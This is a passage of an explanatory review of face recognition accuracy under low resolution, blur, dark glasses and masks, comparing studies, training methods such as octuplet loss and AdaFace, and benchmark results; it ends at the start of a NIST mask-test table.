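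The researchers aligned and cropped every face before shrinking it, so their results reflect the loss of detail but not the mistakes that a detector or landmark finder makes on a tiny face. In *Cross-Resolution Face Verification*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Knoche (2024) warns that these mistakes might make a complete system do even worse.

The sizes here are widths of the whole crop, which are easy to confuse with eye distances. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues, 2022) uses crops for ArcFace that are 112 pixels wide with the eyes 36 pixels apart, so the eye distance is about a third of the width. A European standard for surveillance cameras specifies one pixel per 4 millimetres of face for identifying a person. Knoche calculates that this corresponds to a crop of about 48 by 48 pixels, or about 16 pixels between the eyes.

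### Accuracy at each size

*Octuplet Loss*, a follow-up paper by Knoche, Elkadeem and colleagues (2022), gives figures for the same kind of model, averaged over seven collections. One of them is LFW, and most of the others are harder, with large age gaps, profile views or strangers chosen because they look alike. The eye distances in the table are converted from the crop width.

| Width of the small picture | Approximate eye distance | One sharp, one small: accuracy (%) | Both small: accuracy (%) |
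|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels (unaltered) | 36 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| 56 pixels | 18 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| 28 pixels | 9 | 91.5 | 89.4 |
| 14 pixels | 4.5 | 69.8 | 57.7 |
| 7 pixels | 2 | 50.8 | 51.1 |

Halving the width of the face from 112 to 56 pixels has almost no effect on accuracy. Halving it again to 28 pixels lowers accuracy by a few points, and most of the collapse comes between 28 and 14 pixels. A camera that just meets the European standard therefore captures enough pixels to avoid the collapse, provided that its pictures are sharp.

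Knoche reports in the thesis that pairs of two small pictures were harder in some collections and pairs of one sharp and one small picture in others, so neither kind is harder in general. The 2021 paper describes the mixed pairs as the harder case, but in these later averages that is true only at 7 pixels, where the model does no better than guessing on either kind. At 14 pixels, it did 12 points worse on pairs of two small pictures. The model also fails in different ways on the two kinds of pair, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

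### Why the embeddings of strangers drift together

Knoche and colleagues measured the average distance between embeddings of LFW pictures at each image size. When converted into similarity scores, these distances averaged about 0.7 for two clear pictures of the same person and about 0 for two clear pictures of different people. Shrinking the pictures to roughly 60 pixels changed neither average.

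When both pictures were small, the mated average first fell, to about 0.5 at 19 pixels, while the average for strangers stayed near 0. Below that size both averages rose, and at the smallest sizes two faces scored around 0.9 whether or not they belonged to the same person. With one sharp and one small picture, the mated average kept falling towards the strangers' average, near 0.

The researchers explain this by what the network has learned. Very small faces are unfamiliar to it, and it gives all of them similar embeddings. Sharp faces keep their distinctive ones. The simplified calculation used for the black band works here too. Suppose the embedding of a tiny face has one part of personal detail to three parts of a direction that all tiny faces share, at right angles to the personal part. Take two people whose clear pictures score 0, and two photographs of one person that would score 0.7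 if both were clear. Then:

| Pair | Same person | Different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sharp | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| One sharp, one tiny | 0.7 / √10 ≈ 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Both tiny | (0.7 + 9) / 10 = 0.97 | 9 / 10 = 0.90 | 0.07 |

A little information about the person survives in the last row, but it only moves the score from 0.90 to 0.97.

The best threshold for clear LFW pictures was a similarity of about 0.4. If an operator keeps that threshold, a system that compares a tiny surveillance face with a passport photograph will reject nearly everybody, including the right person. If both pictures are tiny surveillance faces, the same system will match nearly any two strangers. The accuracy figures don't reflect these failures because the testers looked for a new best threshold at every size. Pangelinan and colleagues, however, kept the threshold fixed when they searched a gallery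 of sharp mugshots with tiny probes, and their system rejected nearly everybody.

### Blur compared with other kinds of damage

Low resolution is closely related to blur, which Grm, Štruc and colleagues had already tested in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Deep Learning Models for Face Recognition* (2017). They trained four networks (AlexNet, VGG-Face, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet) on the same 1.8 million photographs, then damaged one picture in each LFW pair with blur, noise, JPEG compression, excess brightness, reduced contrast or missing pixels. Blur lowered the accuracy of all four networks most easily and most consistently. Reduced contrast mattered little, and accuracy stayed well above 90% even with more than 60% of the contrast gone.

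JPEG compression had almost no effect except at the lowest quality setting. At that setting, it replaces every block of 8 by 8 pixels with a single flat colour, which amounts to shrinking the picture by a factor of eight. Accuracy was then about the same as with a blur whose standard deviation was 5 pixels, which leaves a similar amount of information.

The missing-pixel test helps show whether the eyes matter more to recognition than other parts of the face. Blacking out the periocular region reduced every network's accuracy the most, followed by the eyes alone, the nose and the mouth. The periocular region includes the eyes and is larger, so its greater effect may be partly due to its size. GoogLeNet was least affected by missing pixels but lost accuracy fastest under blur, so a network can handle covered faces well and still be sensitive to blur.

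All four networks and their accuracy scores are long out of date, but the advice Grm and colleagues drew from the results is less dated. They suggested either enhancing poor-quality pictures before recognition or adding damaged pictures to the training set.

### Training on mixed resolutions

In 2021, Knoche and colleagues tried the simplest training approach, shrinking a random share of the pictures in each batch to 56, 28, 14 or 7 pixels and otherwise training as before. In a variant, they trained the network on both a sharp and a small version of each photograph and added a penalty for the distance between the two embeddings. The table gives accuracy on LFW when one picture in each pair is sharp and the other is small, with a random width within the range shown.

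| Training | Unaltered | 40–112 pixels | 10–40 pixels | 5–10 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures only | 99.2 | 99.2 | 95.9 | 77.6 | 54.7 |
| Mixed sizes | 99.3 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 87.2 | 71.5 |
| Mixed sizes with distance penalty | 97.4 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 91.5 | 76.8 |

Plain mixing raised scores by almost ten points on faces 5 to 10 pixels wide and by almost 17 on those exactly 5 pixels wide. It didn't lower the score on LFW's clear pictures, but it lowered scores on the harder collections by about a point. The distance penalty helped more on tiny faces, but raised the error rate on clear LFW pictures from 0.8% to 2.6%. The researchers suspect that the penalty makes the network prioritize giving the same photograph the same embedding at every size over telling people apart.

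The network also seemed to have partly learned particular sizes. The accuracy of the model trained with plain mixing peaked clearly at 14 pixels, one of its training sizes, but at 13 pixels it was lower than that of the model trained without small faces. Real cameras capture faces at many sizes, so testing such a model at exactly its four training sizes can overstate its accuracy.

The 2022 paper replaced the penalty with one that also uses different photographs of the same person and photographs of strangers. It builds on the *triplet loss*, which compares three pictures: an anchor A, a positive P (another photograph of the same person) and a negative N (somebody else). With d for the distance between two embeddings and m for a margin,

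loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m)

The loss is zero once the stranger is at least m farther from the anchor than the right person is. The researchers used a margin m of 25, on embeddings they had not scaled to a common length. If the right person is at a distance of 30 and the stranger at 40, the gap is 10 and the loss is 15, so training continues to widen the gap until it reaches 25.

The *octuplet loss* applies this rule to sharp and small pictures together:

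1. Take a batch containing exactly two photographs of each person, and make a small copy of every photograph at 7, 14 or 28 pixels, enlarged again to 112.
2. Compute the embeddings of all originals and all copies.
3. Use each photograph in turn as the anchor, with the other photograph of the same person as the positive. As the negative, pick the stranger in the batch who lies closest to the anchor, since a stranger who is already far away adds nothing to the loss.
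4. Compute the triplet loss for four combinations: all three pictures sharp; a sharp anchor with a small positive and negative; a small anchor with a sharp positive and negative; and all three small.
5. Add up the four losses and adjust the network to reduce the total.

The sum for each anchor uses up to eight pictures, hence the name. They are the anchor, the positive, a small copy of each, and up to four different negatives.

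Each combination serves a different purpose. When the researchers trained with only the all-sharp combination, average accuracy at 7 pixels was 61.2%, compared with 82.5% with only the all-small combination and 83.1% with all four. But training with only the all-small combination gave 92.1% accuracy on clear pictures, compared with 94.7% with all four. The method works on an already trained network, and for the ArcFace model it took about 18 hours on a single graphics card.

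The table shows results for that model before and after the extra training, always for pairs of one sharp and one small picture. The accuracies are again averages over the seven collections. The true accept rates come from Knoche's thesis and are for LFW at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

| Width | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | True accept rate before | True accept rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
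| 112 pixels | 95.0 | 94.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 56 pixels | 94.7 | 94.5 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| 28 pixels | 91.5 | 93.7 | 95.7 | 97.7 |
| 14 pixels | 69.8 | 90.7 | 30.6 | 90.7 |
| 7 pixels | 50.8 | 83.1 | 0.07 | 53.3 |

At 7 pixels, the original model accepted 0.07% of mated pairs at a false accept rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at a rate of 1%, and 9.4% at a rate of 10%. Random scores would do about as well. The retrained model accepted half of the mated pairs at the 0.1% rate, so even a face with about two pixels between the eyes still holds information about identity that the original model could not use. The figure of one half is rough, because LFW has only 3,000 non-mated pairs and the threshold at 0.1% depends on the three highest-scoring ones.

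The retrained model also improved at sizes it was not trained on. On LFW, it reached 90.4% at 8 pixels, 96.9% at 12 and 98.3% at 16. Other networks improved too, though sometimes with a drawback. A model trained with the MagFace method rose from 52.8% to 81.7% at 7 pixels but fell from 96.9% to 94.7% on clear pictures.

A separate test used XQLFW, a version of LFW in which Knoche and colleagues artificially degraded pictures so that the two in a pair differ strongly in quality. After the extra training, the ArcFace model's accuracy rose from 74.2% to 93.3%, and its true accept rate at a false accept rate of 1% rose from 0.27% to 83.1%. The earlier rate was worse than chance because the highest scores went to pairs of strangers. However, the damage in XQLFW is artificial, like the damage in the training pictures.

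### A margin that depends on image quality

Poor training pictures can also harm a network. If a face is too blurred for anyone to recognise, a network trained to name the person can only learn from the background or the type of blur. Many training methods make this worse by giving extra weight to pictures the network gets wrong. *AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) argues that this extra weight should depend on the picture's quality.

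During training, every person has a centre, a direction that their embeddings should point in. Let θ be the angle between a picture's embedding and the right centre. The simplest training rewards a large cos θ. ArcFace rewards a large cos(θ + m) instead, which treats the embedding as if it were farther from its centre than it is, so the network has to pull it in more tightly. AdaFace lets this margin vary. *DaliID* (2023), which uses the same loss for face recognition, gives the quantity to be made large as

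cos(θ + g_angle) − g_add, with g_angle = −m·q and g_add = m·q + m

The quality q runs from −1 for a poor picture to 1 for a good one. The method computes q from the length of the embedding, so nobody has to label the pictures. Sharp faces tend to produce longer embeddings than blurred ones, and the similarity score doesn't depend on length, so the method can use length to estimate quality. The formula is the same as ArcFace's at q = −1, and at q = 0 it subtracts a fixed amount from the cosine without changing the angle.

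The effect shows in how strongly a picture pulls on the network. Part of that pull is the factor

sin(θ + g_angle) / sin θ

With m = 0.4, the value Kim and colleagues used, a sharp picture gets a factor of 0.53 if it lies fairly close to its centre (θ = 45°) and 0.99 if it lies far away (100°). A poor picture gets 1.31 at 45° and 0.85 at 100°. So a sharp picture that the network gets wrong counts for more than one it gets right, as in other methods, while a blurred picture that it can't identify counts for relatively little.

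AdaFace's measured gain over ArcFace and CurricularFace is modest. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) lists results for TinyFace, a collection of faces that were small in the original photographs. When trained on the same photographs, AdaFace ranked the right person first in 72.0% of searches and ArcFace in 71.1%. On a different training set, AdaFace reached 68.2% and CurricularFace, a 2020 method that gives hard pictures more weight as training goes on, reached 63.7%.

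### Enlarging the face by super-resolution

A third remedy improves the picture rather than the recognition network. *Super-resolution* uses a second network, trained on pairs of low- and high-resolution pictures, to fill in the missing detail, whereas bicubic enlargement only interpolates between the remaining pixels.

Many sharp faces shrink to the same small one, which makes the original hard to recover. Two neighbouring pixels with brightness 40 and 120 average to 80, and so do two pixels that were both 80. The 80 alone doesn't show whether there was an edge between them. A face reduced to 14 by 14 pixels has this problem at every point, with one known value for every 64 unknown ones. The network fills in the missing detail with what was typical of its training faces. The result may show crisp eyelids and a clear mouth line that fit the small picture perfectly but belong to somebody else.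 The generated eyes in Cho and colleagues' portraits were plausible in the same way.

Knoche's thesis reviews a long series of these methods and notes that several of them aim for a pleasing picture and ignore identity. Later ones add a recognition network to the training and penalise the distance between the embedding of the enlarged face and that of the true sharp face. This discourages details that change the identity, but it can't bring back information that is no longer in the picture. It can only make better use of what remains, which the octuplet loss also does without generating a face image. Massoli and colleagues, whose work the thesis cites, found that training a recognition network directly on low-resolution images can work better than super-resolution followed by recognition.

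Another practical advantage of the direct route is that it returns a score, and the operator can at least take a low score as a warning. A super-resolved portrait looks like a photograph, and an examiner who compares it with a list of candidates cannot tell which details came from the camera.

### Faces that were small when the camera took them

Shrinking a good photograph is a controlled experiment, but Knoche cites several studies showing that shrunken images differ from images that were small from the start. Knoche adds that shrinking itself gives different results in different software packages.

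In 2022, De Freitas Pereira and colleagues used faces that were small in the original pictures when they repeated tests they had first run eight years earlier. The SCface collection contains pictures taken at three distances by surveillance cameras mounted slightly above head height. At the farthest distance, a face is about 20 pixels high. The researchers compared each surveillance picture with a passport-quality photograph, using one threshold for all three distances, set for a false match rate of 0.1%. Their best network, a 100-layer ArcFace model, matched every pair of images of the same person at the closest distance but missed about 65% at the farthest. Two of the other three networks missed more than 90% at that distance.

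In the simulated tests on LFW, the smaller ArcFace model missed 4% of mated pairs at 28 pixels and 69% at 14. Recognition of the real faces, at about 20 pixels, was thus nearly as poor as recognition of simulated ones at 14. The comparison is loose because the people, cameras and networks differ, but it fits the suspicion that simulation understates the problem.

The same study judged that deep learning has mastered strong occlusion. On the AR database, whose volunteers posed in sunglasses and scarves, the three newer networks missed only about 1% of mated pairs at the same false match rate. An older one, a version of FaceNet, missed 29% with sunglasses. The newer networks' results are a great improvement on Mehdipour Ghazi and Ekenel's 2016 tests on the same database, although those tested searches rather than verification. The study's judgment is still too strong for covered faces in general,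 because the test set had 43 people, photographed from the front in a studio, and the researchers aligned the faces by hand-marked eye positions, which removes one of the main ways dark glasses cause errors. The networks failed on SCface even with the same help with alignment and a test set of the same size.

Low resolution is still an open problem in 2026, although scores have risen. Babnik and colleagues tested AdaFace and their own method, FunFace, on three collections of low-quality images. TinyFace contains 169,403 small faces of 5,139 people. SurvFace comes from surveillance cameras. DroneSURF contains video of 58 people, filmed by a drone that either follows them (active) or watches an area (passive). For TinyFace and DroneSURF, the table gives the share of searches that ranked the right person first, and for SurvFace, the true accept rate at two false accept rates, all in percent.

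| Method and training set | TinyFace | DroneSURF, active | DroneSURF, passive | SurvFace at 10% | SurvFace at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, MS1MV2 | 68.2 | 59.0 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 7.6 |
| FunFace, MS1MV2 | 69.1 | 65.2 | 32.7 | 34.4 | 11.9 |
| AdaFace, WebFace4M | 72.0 | 72.9 | 41.6 | 41.2 | 10.4 |
| FunFace, WebFace4M | 73.3 | 75.1 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 16.2 |

Every model in this table scores at least 99.8% on LFW. A buyer who looked only at that score could not tell the models apart, and would not expect any of them to rank the wrong person first in more than half of the searches on passive drone video, even though each search has only 58 people to choose from.

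FunFace extends AdaFace with a second estimate of how useful a picture is. It divides the picture's similarity to the right person's centre by its similarity to the nearest other person's centre, and combines this ratio with the length of the embedding. A sharp picture of a face turned far to the side may have a long embedding but still be hard to distinguish from pictures of other people, which the ratio can reflect.

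The table makes this idea's contribution look clearer than it is. Babnik and colleagues also trained FunFace on more heavily altered pictures, adding noise, blacked-out rectangles, shifts and rotations. When they trained AdaFace on the same altered pictures, it reached 73.0% on TinyFace, only 0.3 points behind FunFace, or about 12 of 3,728 searches. When trained without any alterations, the two scored 71.0% and 71.1%. Most of the improvement on TinyFace therefore came from the altered training pictures, the remedy Grm and colleagues had proposed nine years earlier.

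The choice of training photographs mattered even more. Training AdaFace on WebFace4M instead of MS1MV2 raised its score on active drone video by 14 points. WebFace4M has fewer pictures than MS1MV2 (4.2 million versus 5.8 million) but shows more people (205,000 versus 85,000).

Scores were lowest on SurvFace, where AdaFace's quality-dependent margin did not help. Trained on MS1MV2, AdaFace had a true accept rate of 7.6% at a false accept rate of 1%, below MagFace (9.5%) and ElasticFace (10.4%), which use other kinds of variable margin. Even the best model in the table rejected 84% of the pairs showing the same person when its threshold was set to accept one in a hundred pairs showing different people.

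## Dark glasses in one-to-many searches

A person in a small, blurred surveillance picture may also be wearing sunglasses. Tian and colleagues measured how much dark glasses and blur harm a search, separately and together. They used software to add dark glasses to 15,088 sharp photographs, then searched for the people in a gallery of clear photographs. In 575 searches for women using an AdaFace model, glasses alone caused 3 rank-one misidentifications, blur alone caused 1, and the two together caused 26. The paper first appeared in December 2024, and they presented it at an IEEE conference on face and gesture recognition in May 2025.

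### Drawn glasses and real ones

The experiment required pairs of pictures that differed only in the glasses, and no existing collection had enough of them. In the AR database, all the volunteers wore the same model of sunglasses, and each came to only two sessions, which leaves one picture per person for the gallery. The researchers started with a University of Notre Dame collection of 6,669 photographs of 575 women and 8,419 of 687 men, taken under controlled conditions over many sessions. They used FaceLab, a commercial phone app, to add dark glasses of varying styles to the pictures, and processed by hand the 2 to 3% on which the app initially failed. Researchers can get the finished set, ND-sunglasses, for free if their institution signs a release agreement with the University of Notre Dame (2025).

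To check the drawn glasses against real ones, Tian and colleagues went back to AR, which has pictures of each person with a neutral face, smiling, and wearing real sunglasses. They drew glasses on the neutral picture, then compared this version and the real-sunglasses picture with the smiling one. Comparing the drawn version with the original neutral picture would have been too easy, because they are identical outside the glasses. The drawn glasses gave higher similarity scores than the real ones. The researchers suggest that bright reflections on the lenses further lowered the scores for real glasses.

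They take this as evidence that the app preserves the person's identity. The same evidence also implies that drawn glasses do less harm than real ones, so the experiment probably understates the problem.

In *On Recognizing Occluded Faces in the Wild*, Erakın, Demir and Ekenel (2021) found a much larger gap between artificial and real coverings. They collected web photographs of public figures and searched for 161 of them in a gallery with three clear pictures of each. A 100-layer ArcFace model ranked the right person first in 99.57% of searches with uncovered faces, 98.25% with a black patch painted over the eyes, and 86.60% with real sunglasses. The researchers attribute the gap to real glasses varying in texture and in how much of the face they cover, whereas the painted patch is always the same.

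The way the pictures were collected probably widened the gap. An uncovered picture was kept only if a face network scored its similarity to a reference picture of the same person above 0.5, but the threshold for pictures with glasses was only 0.2. The uncovered pictures, which were also the basis for the painted ones, were therefore easier to match from the start.

Pararajasingham (2026), in *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification*, tested a 2021 model called SFace on 24 people from the same collection, wearing real sunglasses. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random mated pair scores higher than a random non-mated pair, fell from 0.9991 on clear faces to 0.9440 with sunglasses. The non-mated pair scored higher about once in 18 times with sunglasses, compared with about once in 1,100 on clear faces.

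Few of these errors came from the face detector. The test compared 277 pictures with 24 stored ones, and 48 comparisons failed, as many as two undetected faces would produce. Two missed faces out of 277 can explain at most 0.7 of the 5.5 points lost. Alignment mattered far more. When Pararajasingham gave SFace unaligned faces that were also cropped differently, its AUC on clear faces was 0.8689, lower than on aligned faces in sunglasses.

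### Equal harm from glasses, blur and lost pixels

For the main experiment, Tian and colleagues used each person's newest photograph as the probe and the older ones, about 11 per person, as the gallery. They picked 575 of the men at random to match the number of women and ran the searches for each sex separately. One model was trained with the ArcFace method and the other with AdaFace. Both had the same 100-layer design and training photographs, so any difference between their results should come from the training method.

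The researchers first measured how far the glasses lowered the right person's score. They then found that a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation (σ) of 4.6 pixels, or a reduction to 37 by 37 pixels, lowered it about as much. They measured the change with d′, but here it compares the right person's scores before and after the damage, so a larger value means more harm. For women and the AdaFace model, d′ was 2.67 with glasses, 2.81 with blur and 2.70 at 37 by 37 pixels.

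The three values are close because the researchers chose the blur and the resolution to match the effect of the glasses. The comparison shows how much blur or loss of resolution does as much harm as the glasses. The photograph with glasses still looks sharp to a person, while the blurred and low-resolution ones look plainly poor. An operator who judges probes by their sharpness would overrate the one with glasses.

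The figure of 4.6 pixels applies only to pictures of the size used in this experiment, but the width of 37 pixels is easier to compare with other tests. If the faces were cropped in the usual way, a picture 37 pixels across has about 12 pixels between the eyes. That is above the range where accuracy collapsed in Knoche's tests, which is consistent with shrinking alone causing no errors here.

Glasses had much less effect on the highest score for a wrong person, with a d′ of 0.30 for women. Searches with a covered probe therefore fail mainly because the right person's score falls. In the 2023 study, Bhatta and colleagues found the same for blurred and low-resolution probes.

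### Why two moderate defects cause so many errors

The table gives the AdaFace results for 575 women and 575 men. Tian and colleagues measured the fall in the right person's lead with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the values in one distribution have to move to match another. When nearly all the leads shrink, this distance is roughly the drop in the average lead.

| Probe | Fall in lead, women | Wrong person first, women | Fall in lead, men | Wrong person first, men |
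|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Glasses | 0.191 | 3 (0.522%) | 0.190 | 0 |
| Blur | 0.194 | 1 (0.174%) | 0.190 | 0 |
| 37 by 37 pixels | 0.188 | 0 | 0.187 | 0 |
| Glasses and blur | 0.370 | 26 (4.522%) | 0.360 | 9 (1.565%) |
| Glasses and 37 by 37 pixels | 0.336 | 19 (3.304%) | 0.333 | 5 (0.870%) |

For women, the score drops caused by glasses and blur separately add up to 0.385, and the two defects together caused a drop of 0.370, so their effects on the scores are almost exactly additive. Errors increased by much more than the sum, from 3 and 1 with the separate defects to 26 with both. The ArcFace model made no errors with any single defect, but it put the wrong person first for 21 women and 5 men when the researchers combined glasses and blur.

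This happens because a first defect can remove much of the lead without changing any result, and a second defect of the same size then pushes the lead below zero for many people.

Suppose the leads on clear pictures follow a bell curve with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.12. These two numbers are made up, but the falls of 0.19 and 0.37 are close to the measured ones.

| Probe | Average lead | Distance from zero, in standard deviations | Share below zero | Expected errors in 575 searches |
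|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.55 | 4.6 | 0.0002% | 0.001 |
| One defect | 0.36 | 3.0 | 0.13% | 0.8 |
| Two defects | 0.18 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 38 |

The second defect lowers the average about as much as the first, but it multiplies the number of errors by about 50. The real leads don't follow a bell curve exactly, and Tian and colleagues preferred the Wasserstein distance partly because it doesn't assume one.

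The same mechanism can explain most of the difference between the sexes. Glasses and blur reduced the lead by nearly the same amount for women (0.370) and men (0.360). But women had smaller leads on clear pictures, so more of their leads fell below zero, and they had almost three times as many errors as men.

Shrinking the probes to 37 by 37 pixels caused no errors, but it reduced the lead about as much as the glasses did, and 19 women lost first place when their probes had both defects. Counting only errors would miss this harm. The difference between 3, 1 and 0 errors is also weak evidence of which single defect is worst, because the falls in the lead, which use all 575 searches, are almost equal.

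### A small gallery with everyone in it

The 4.5% error rate can't be assumed to hold for a police database. Each search covered only 575 people, and the right person's lead over the others tends to be smaller in larger galleries. The gallery also held about 11 good photographs of each person, and the right person's score was the best from those photographs. MORPH, the mugshot collection, averages between 4 and 6.4 pictures per person.

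The 2023 study by Bhatta and colleagues provides a rough comparison. They searched MORPH galleries of at least 2,797 women with an ArcFace model, and a blur of σ = 5 alone caused more than 1% of searches to rank the wrong person first. The ArcFace model in the sunglasses experiment made no errors at σ = 4.6. The slightly stronger blur and the different photographs may also have contributed to the higher error rate in the 2023 study.

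Everyone in the Notre Dame collection identified as Caucasian, so the experiment gives no information about other groups. Bhatta and colleagues compared African-American and Caucasian people in 2023, but did not test glasses. With heavily blurred or very small probes, they found a much larger difference between women and men than between the two racial groups.

Every person in the probes was also in the gallery, so the experiment doesn't cover searches for someone who is missing from it. In their 2025 paper, Bhatta and colleagues tested a way to recognise such searches, including on Notre Dame probes with sunglasses. The method checks where three other pictures of the top-ranked person appear in the list. If the top result is right, the other three should also rank near the top. If the match came from a chance resemblance in one picture, such as a similar expression or beard, they should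 rank further down. The researchers trained a small network to tell the two patterns apart.

The table shows how often this network judged correctly whether the person was in the gallery. Guessing would give 50%.

| Face recognition model | Women, clear | Women, sunglasses | Men, clear | Men, sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 96.3 | 73.0 | 93.8 | 74.8 |
| ArcFace | 93.4 | 78.6 | 95.7 | 83.3 |
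| AdaFace | 95.1 | 95.1 | 96.7 | 94.8 |
| TransFace | 96.3 | 93.3 | 97.6 | 96.2 |

TransFace uses a transformer, a network design that processes the picture in patches. TransFace and AdaFace lost little accuracy, while ArcFace lost 12 to 15 points. AdaFace's training method may not explain its advantage over ArcFace. Tian and colleagues found the two methods about equally sensitive to glasses when both models had learned from the same photographs, and in the 2025 test only the AdaFace model had trained on altered pictures. Each percentage rests on only about 200 searches, so one point is about two searches.

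Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate network for each sex and each type of damage. An operator would have to sort the probes by type of damage before using the method as tested.

### Adding glasses to the gallery

According to Tian and colleagues, glasses can lower a score by hiding the eyes and by creating a mismatch between a picture with glasses and one without. An operator can't recover the hidden eyes, but can remove the mismatch by drawing glasses on the gallery pictures too, which doesn't require retraining.

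With AdaFace, the women's lead fell by 0.136 instead of 0.191 when glasses were drawn on every gallery picture, which recovered 29% of the loss. The table gives the recovered share for both models.

| Gallery pictures with glasses | Women, AdaFace | Women, ArcFace | Men, AdaFace | Men, ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per person | 10.5% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 16.0% |
| All | 28.8% | 28.4% | 35.8% | 37.6% |

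The paper's conclusion gives 35.79% as the result for women, but in its table that figure belongs to men.

These percentages describe the lead, not the share of errors avoided. Glasses alone had caused only three errors, too few to measure an improvement. The glasses in the gallery also differed in style from those in the probe, and Tian and colleagues suggest that matching the style might help more.

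This remedy has a drawback in systems that use a threshold. Drawing glasses on the gallery pictures also changed the scores of wrong people. Relative to their usual spread, these scores moved further than the right person's (a d′ of 1.66 compared with 1.32 for women). Black bands on both pictures probably had a similar effect. The ranking still improved because the right person's lead grew. But an operator who kept the old threshold would probably get more false matches, so the system would need a new threshold for probes with glasses.

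Earlier results for ordinary eyeglasses help separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the hidden detail, because clear lenses leave the eyes visible. *Face Synthesis for Eyeglass-Robust Face Recognition* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) tested a 22-layer network on web photographs of 1,710 people with and without glasses. The glasses mostly had thick black frames. The true accept rates are for a false accept rate of one in 10,000.

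| Glasses in | True accept rate (%) | Right person first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither picture | 96.1 | 98.5 |
| Both pictures | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| The probe only | 88.1 | 95.6 |
| Some probes and some gallery pictures | 78.2 | 92.3 |

Glasses in the probe alone lowered the true accept rate by 8 points, while glasses in both pictures lowered it by only 2. The mismatch would account for about three quarters of the loss, although some people may have worn the same frames in both pictures, which would have made them easier to recognise. For dark glasses, removing the mismatch recovered at most 38% of the fall in the lead. The measures differ, but the smaller recovery is what one would expect if dark lenses do most of their harm by hiding the eyes.

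The mixed case was the hardest. Scores rise for some pairs of strangers because both wear glasses, and fall for some pairs of pictures of the same person because only one shows glasses. This is a reason to treat the whole gallery the same way, and may partly explain why drawing glasses on one picture per person helped less.

The opposite approach is to remove the glasses from the probe. This takes less computing because there is only one picture to change, but the software has to generate the eyes hidden by the dark lenses. Tian and colleagues avoided this approach for that reason. A similarity score is also a poor way to check whether the removal worked. *Unwarping the Lens* (2026), a paper on removing glasses from video, reports an average similarity of 0.87 for 72 pairs of real photographs taken for the study, each showing the same person with and without ordinary eyeglasses. On a different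 set of faces, an editing tool scored 0.95 because it left the area around the eyes largely unchanged. A score higher than that of real pairs can therefore mean that the software barely removed anything.

### Sunglasses in the training pictures

A network can also handle sunglasses badly because few of its training photographs show them. To find out how rare they are, Tian and colleagues trained a detector on about 25,000 hand-sorted pictures of faces with dark glasses, ordinary glasses or no glasses. When they ran it on WebFace4M, it marked 115,818 photographs as showing dark glasses. The paper reports this as 3.8%, but 115,818 out of 4 million is 2.9%.

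Both figures are rough estimates. The detector was right on 93.3% of its own test pictures, where the three kinds were about equally common. Faces without sunglasses are far more common in WebFace4M, so if the detector wrongly marked just 1% of them, about 39,000 of the 115,818 detections would be false.

To see whether training on more sunglasses pictures would help, the researchers built training sets of 500,000 pictures from people who had at least one picture with dark glasses. They replaced ordinary pictures with sunglasses pictures until these made up 10%, 20% or 23% of the set. Raising the share from 0 to 23% reduced rank-one misidentifications among women in sunglasses by 42.87%. With sunglasses pictures made by the face generator Vec2Face, the reduction was 57.17%. In both cases, the model trained on the highest share of sunglasses pictures ranked every man correctly.

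The paper doesn't give the number of errors behind these percentages, but they match a fall from 14 women out of 575 to 8 with the real pictures and 6 with the generated ones. If those counts are right, the real and generated pictures differ by only two women, which is too few to show that the generated ones work better.

Adding pictures of people in sunglasses to the training data did little harm to ordinary recognition. Average accuracy on five standard test sets was 95.31% with no such pictures, 95.22% when 23% of the training pictures showed real sunglasses, and 95.17% when 23% showed generated ones. A developer who checked only those tests would not notice whether a model had trained on sunglasses.

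The gain may be smaller for a model trained on a full-sized set. The model trained on 500,000 pictures without sunglasses apparently made 14 errors, while the full-sized AdaFace model in the main experiment made only 3. Tian and colleagues left a test with a full-sized training set for later work.

Guo and colleagues had already tried something similar at that scale, with ordinary glasses. They drew glasses on a copy of each of 5 million training photographs, trained a network on the originals and the copies, and compared it with one trained in the same way on the originals alone. When only the probe had glasses, the true accept rate at a false accept rate of one in a million rose from 62.6% to 67.9%. In the mixed case, it rose from 46.7% to 66.8%. For pairs without glasses, it fell from 87.0% to 85.9%.

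## Face masks compared with covered eyes

A surgical mask hides the nose, mouth and chin but leaves the eyes visible, roughly the reverse of dark glasses. When masks became common in 2020, developers had a strong reason to make their algorithms handle them, and NIST measured how well they did. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms from before the pandemic. The best ones failed to match about 0.3% of travellers without masks and about 5% of those in the largest masks. By December 2023, the lowest failure rate with masks in NIST's test was 0.6%. NIST did not test covered eyes in its mask reports, so they can't show whether recognition of people in sunglasses also improved.

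### NIST's mask tests

The stored pictures were about a million portraits from US immigration offices, and the probes were 5.2 million webcam pictures from border crossings. The webcam pictures averaged only 38 pixels between the eyes. Border staff took them quickly, so many heads were tilted and some faces were too dark. Software found the facial landmarks in each probe and drew a solid mask over the lower face. The masks were either wide, like surgical masks, or round, like N95 respirators. A low mask left the nose uncovered, a medium one covered it in the usual way, and a high one reached nearly to the eyes, hiding about 70% of the face.

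Each algorithm used a single threshold throughout, set so that it falsely accepted 1 in 100,000 non-mated pairs without masks. This avoids the problem with the black-band results, where the threshold changed with the covering. The table gives the false non-match rate in percent for five of the 89 algorithms.

| Algorithm | No mask | Low, wide, blue | Medium, wide, blue | High, wide, blue | Medium, round, blue | Medium, wide, black |
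|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
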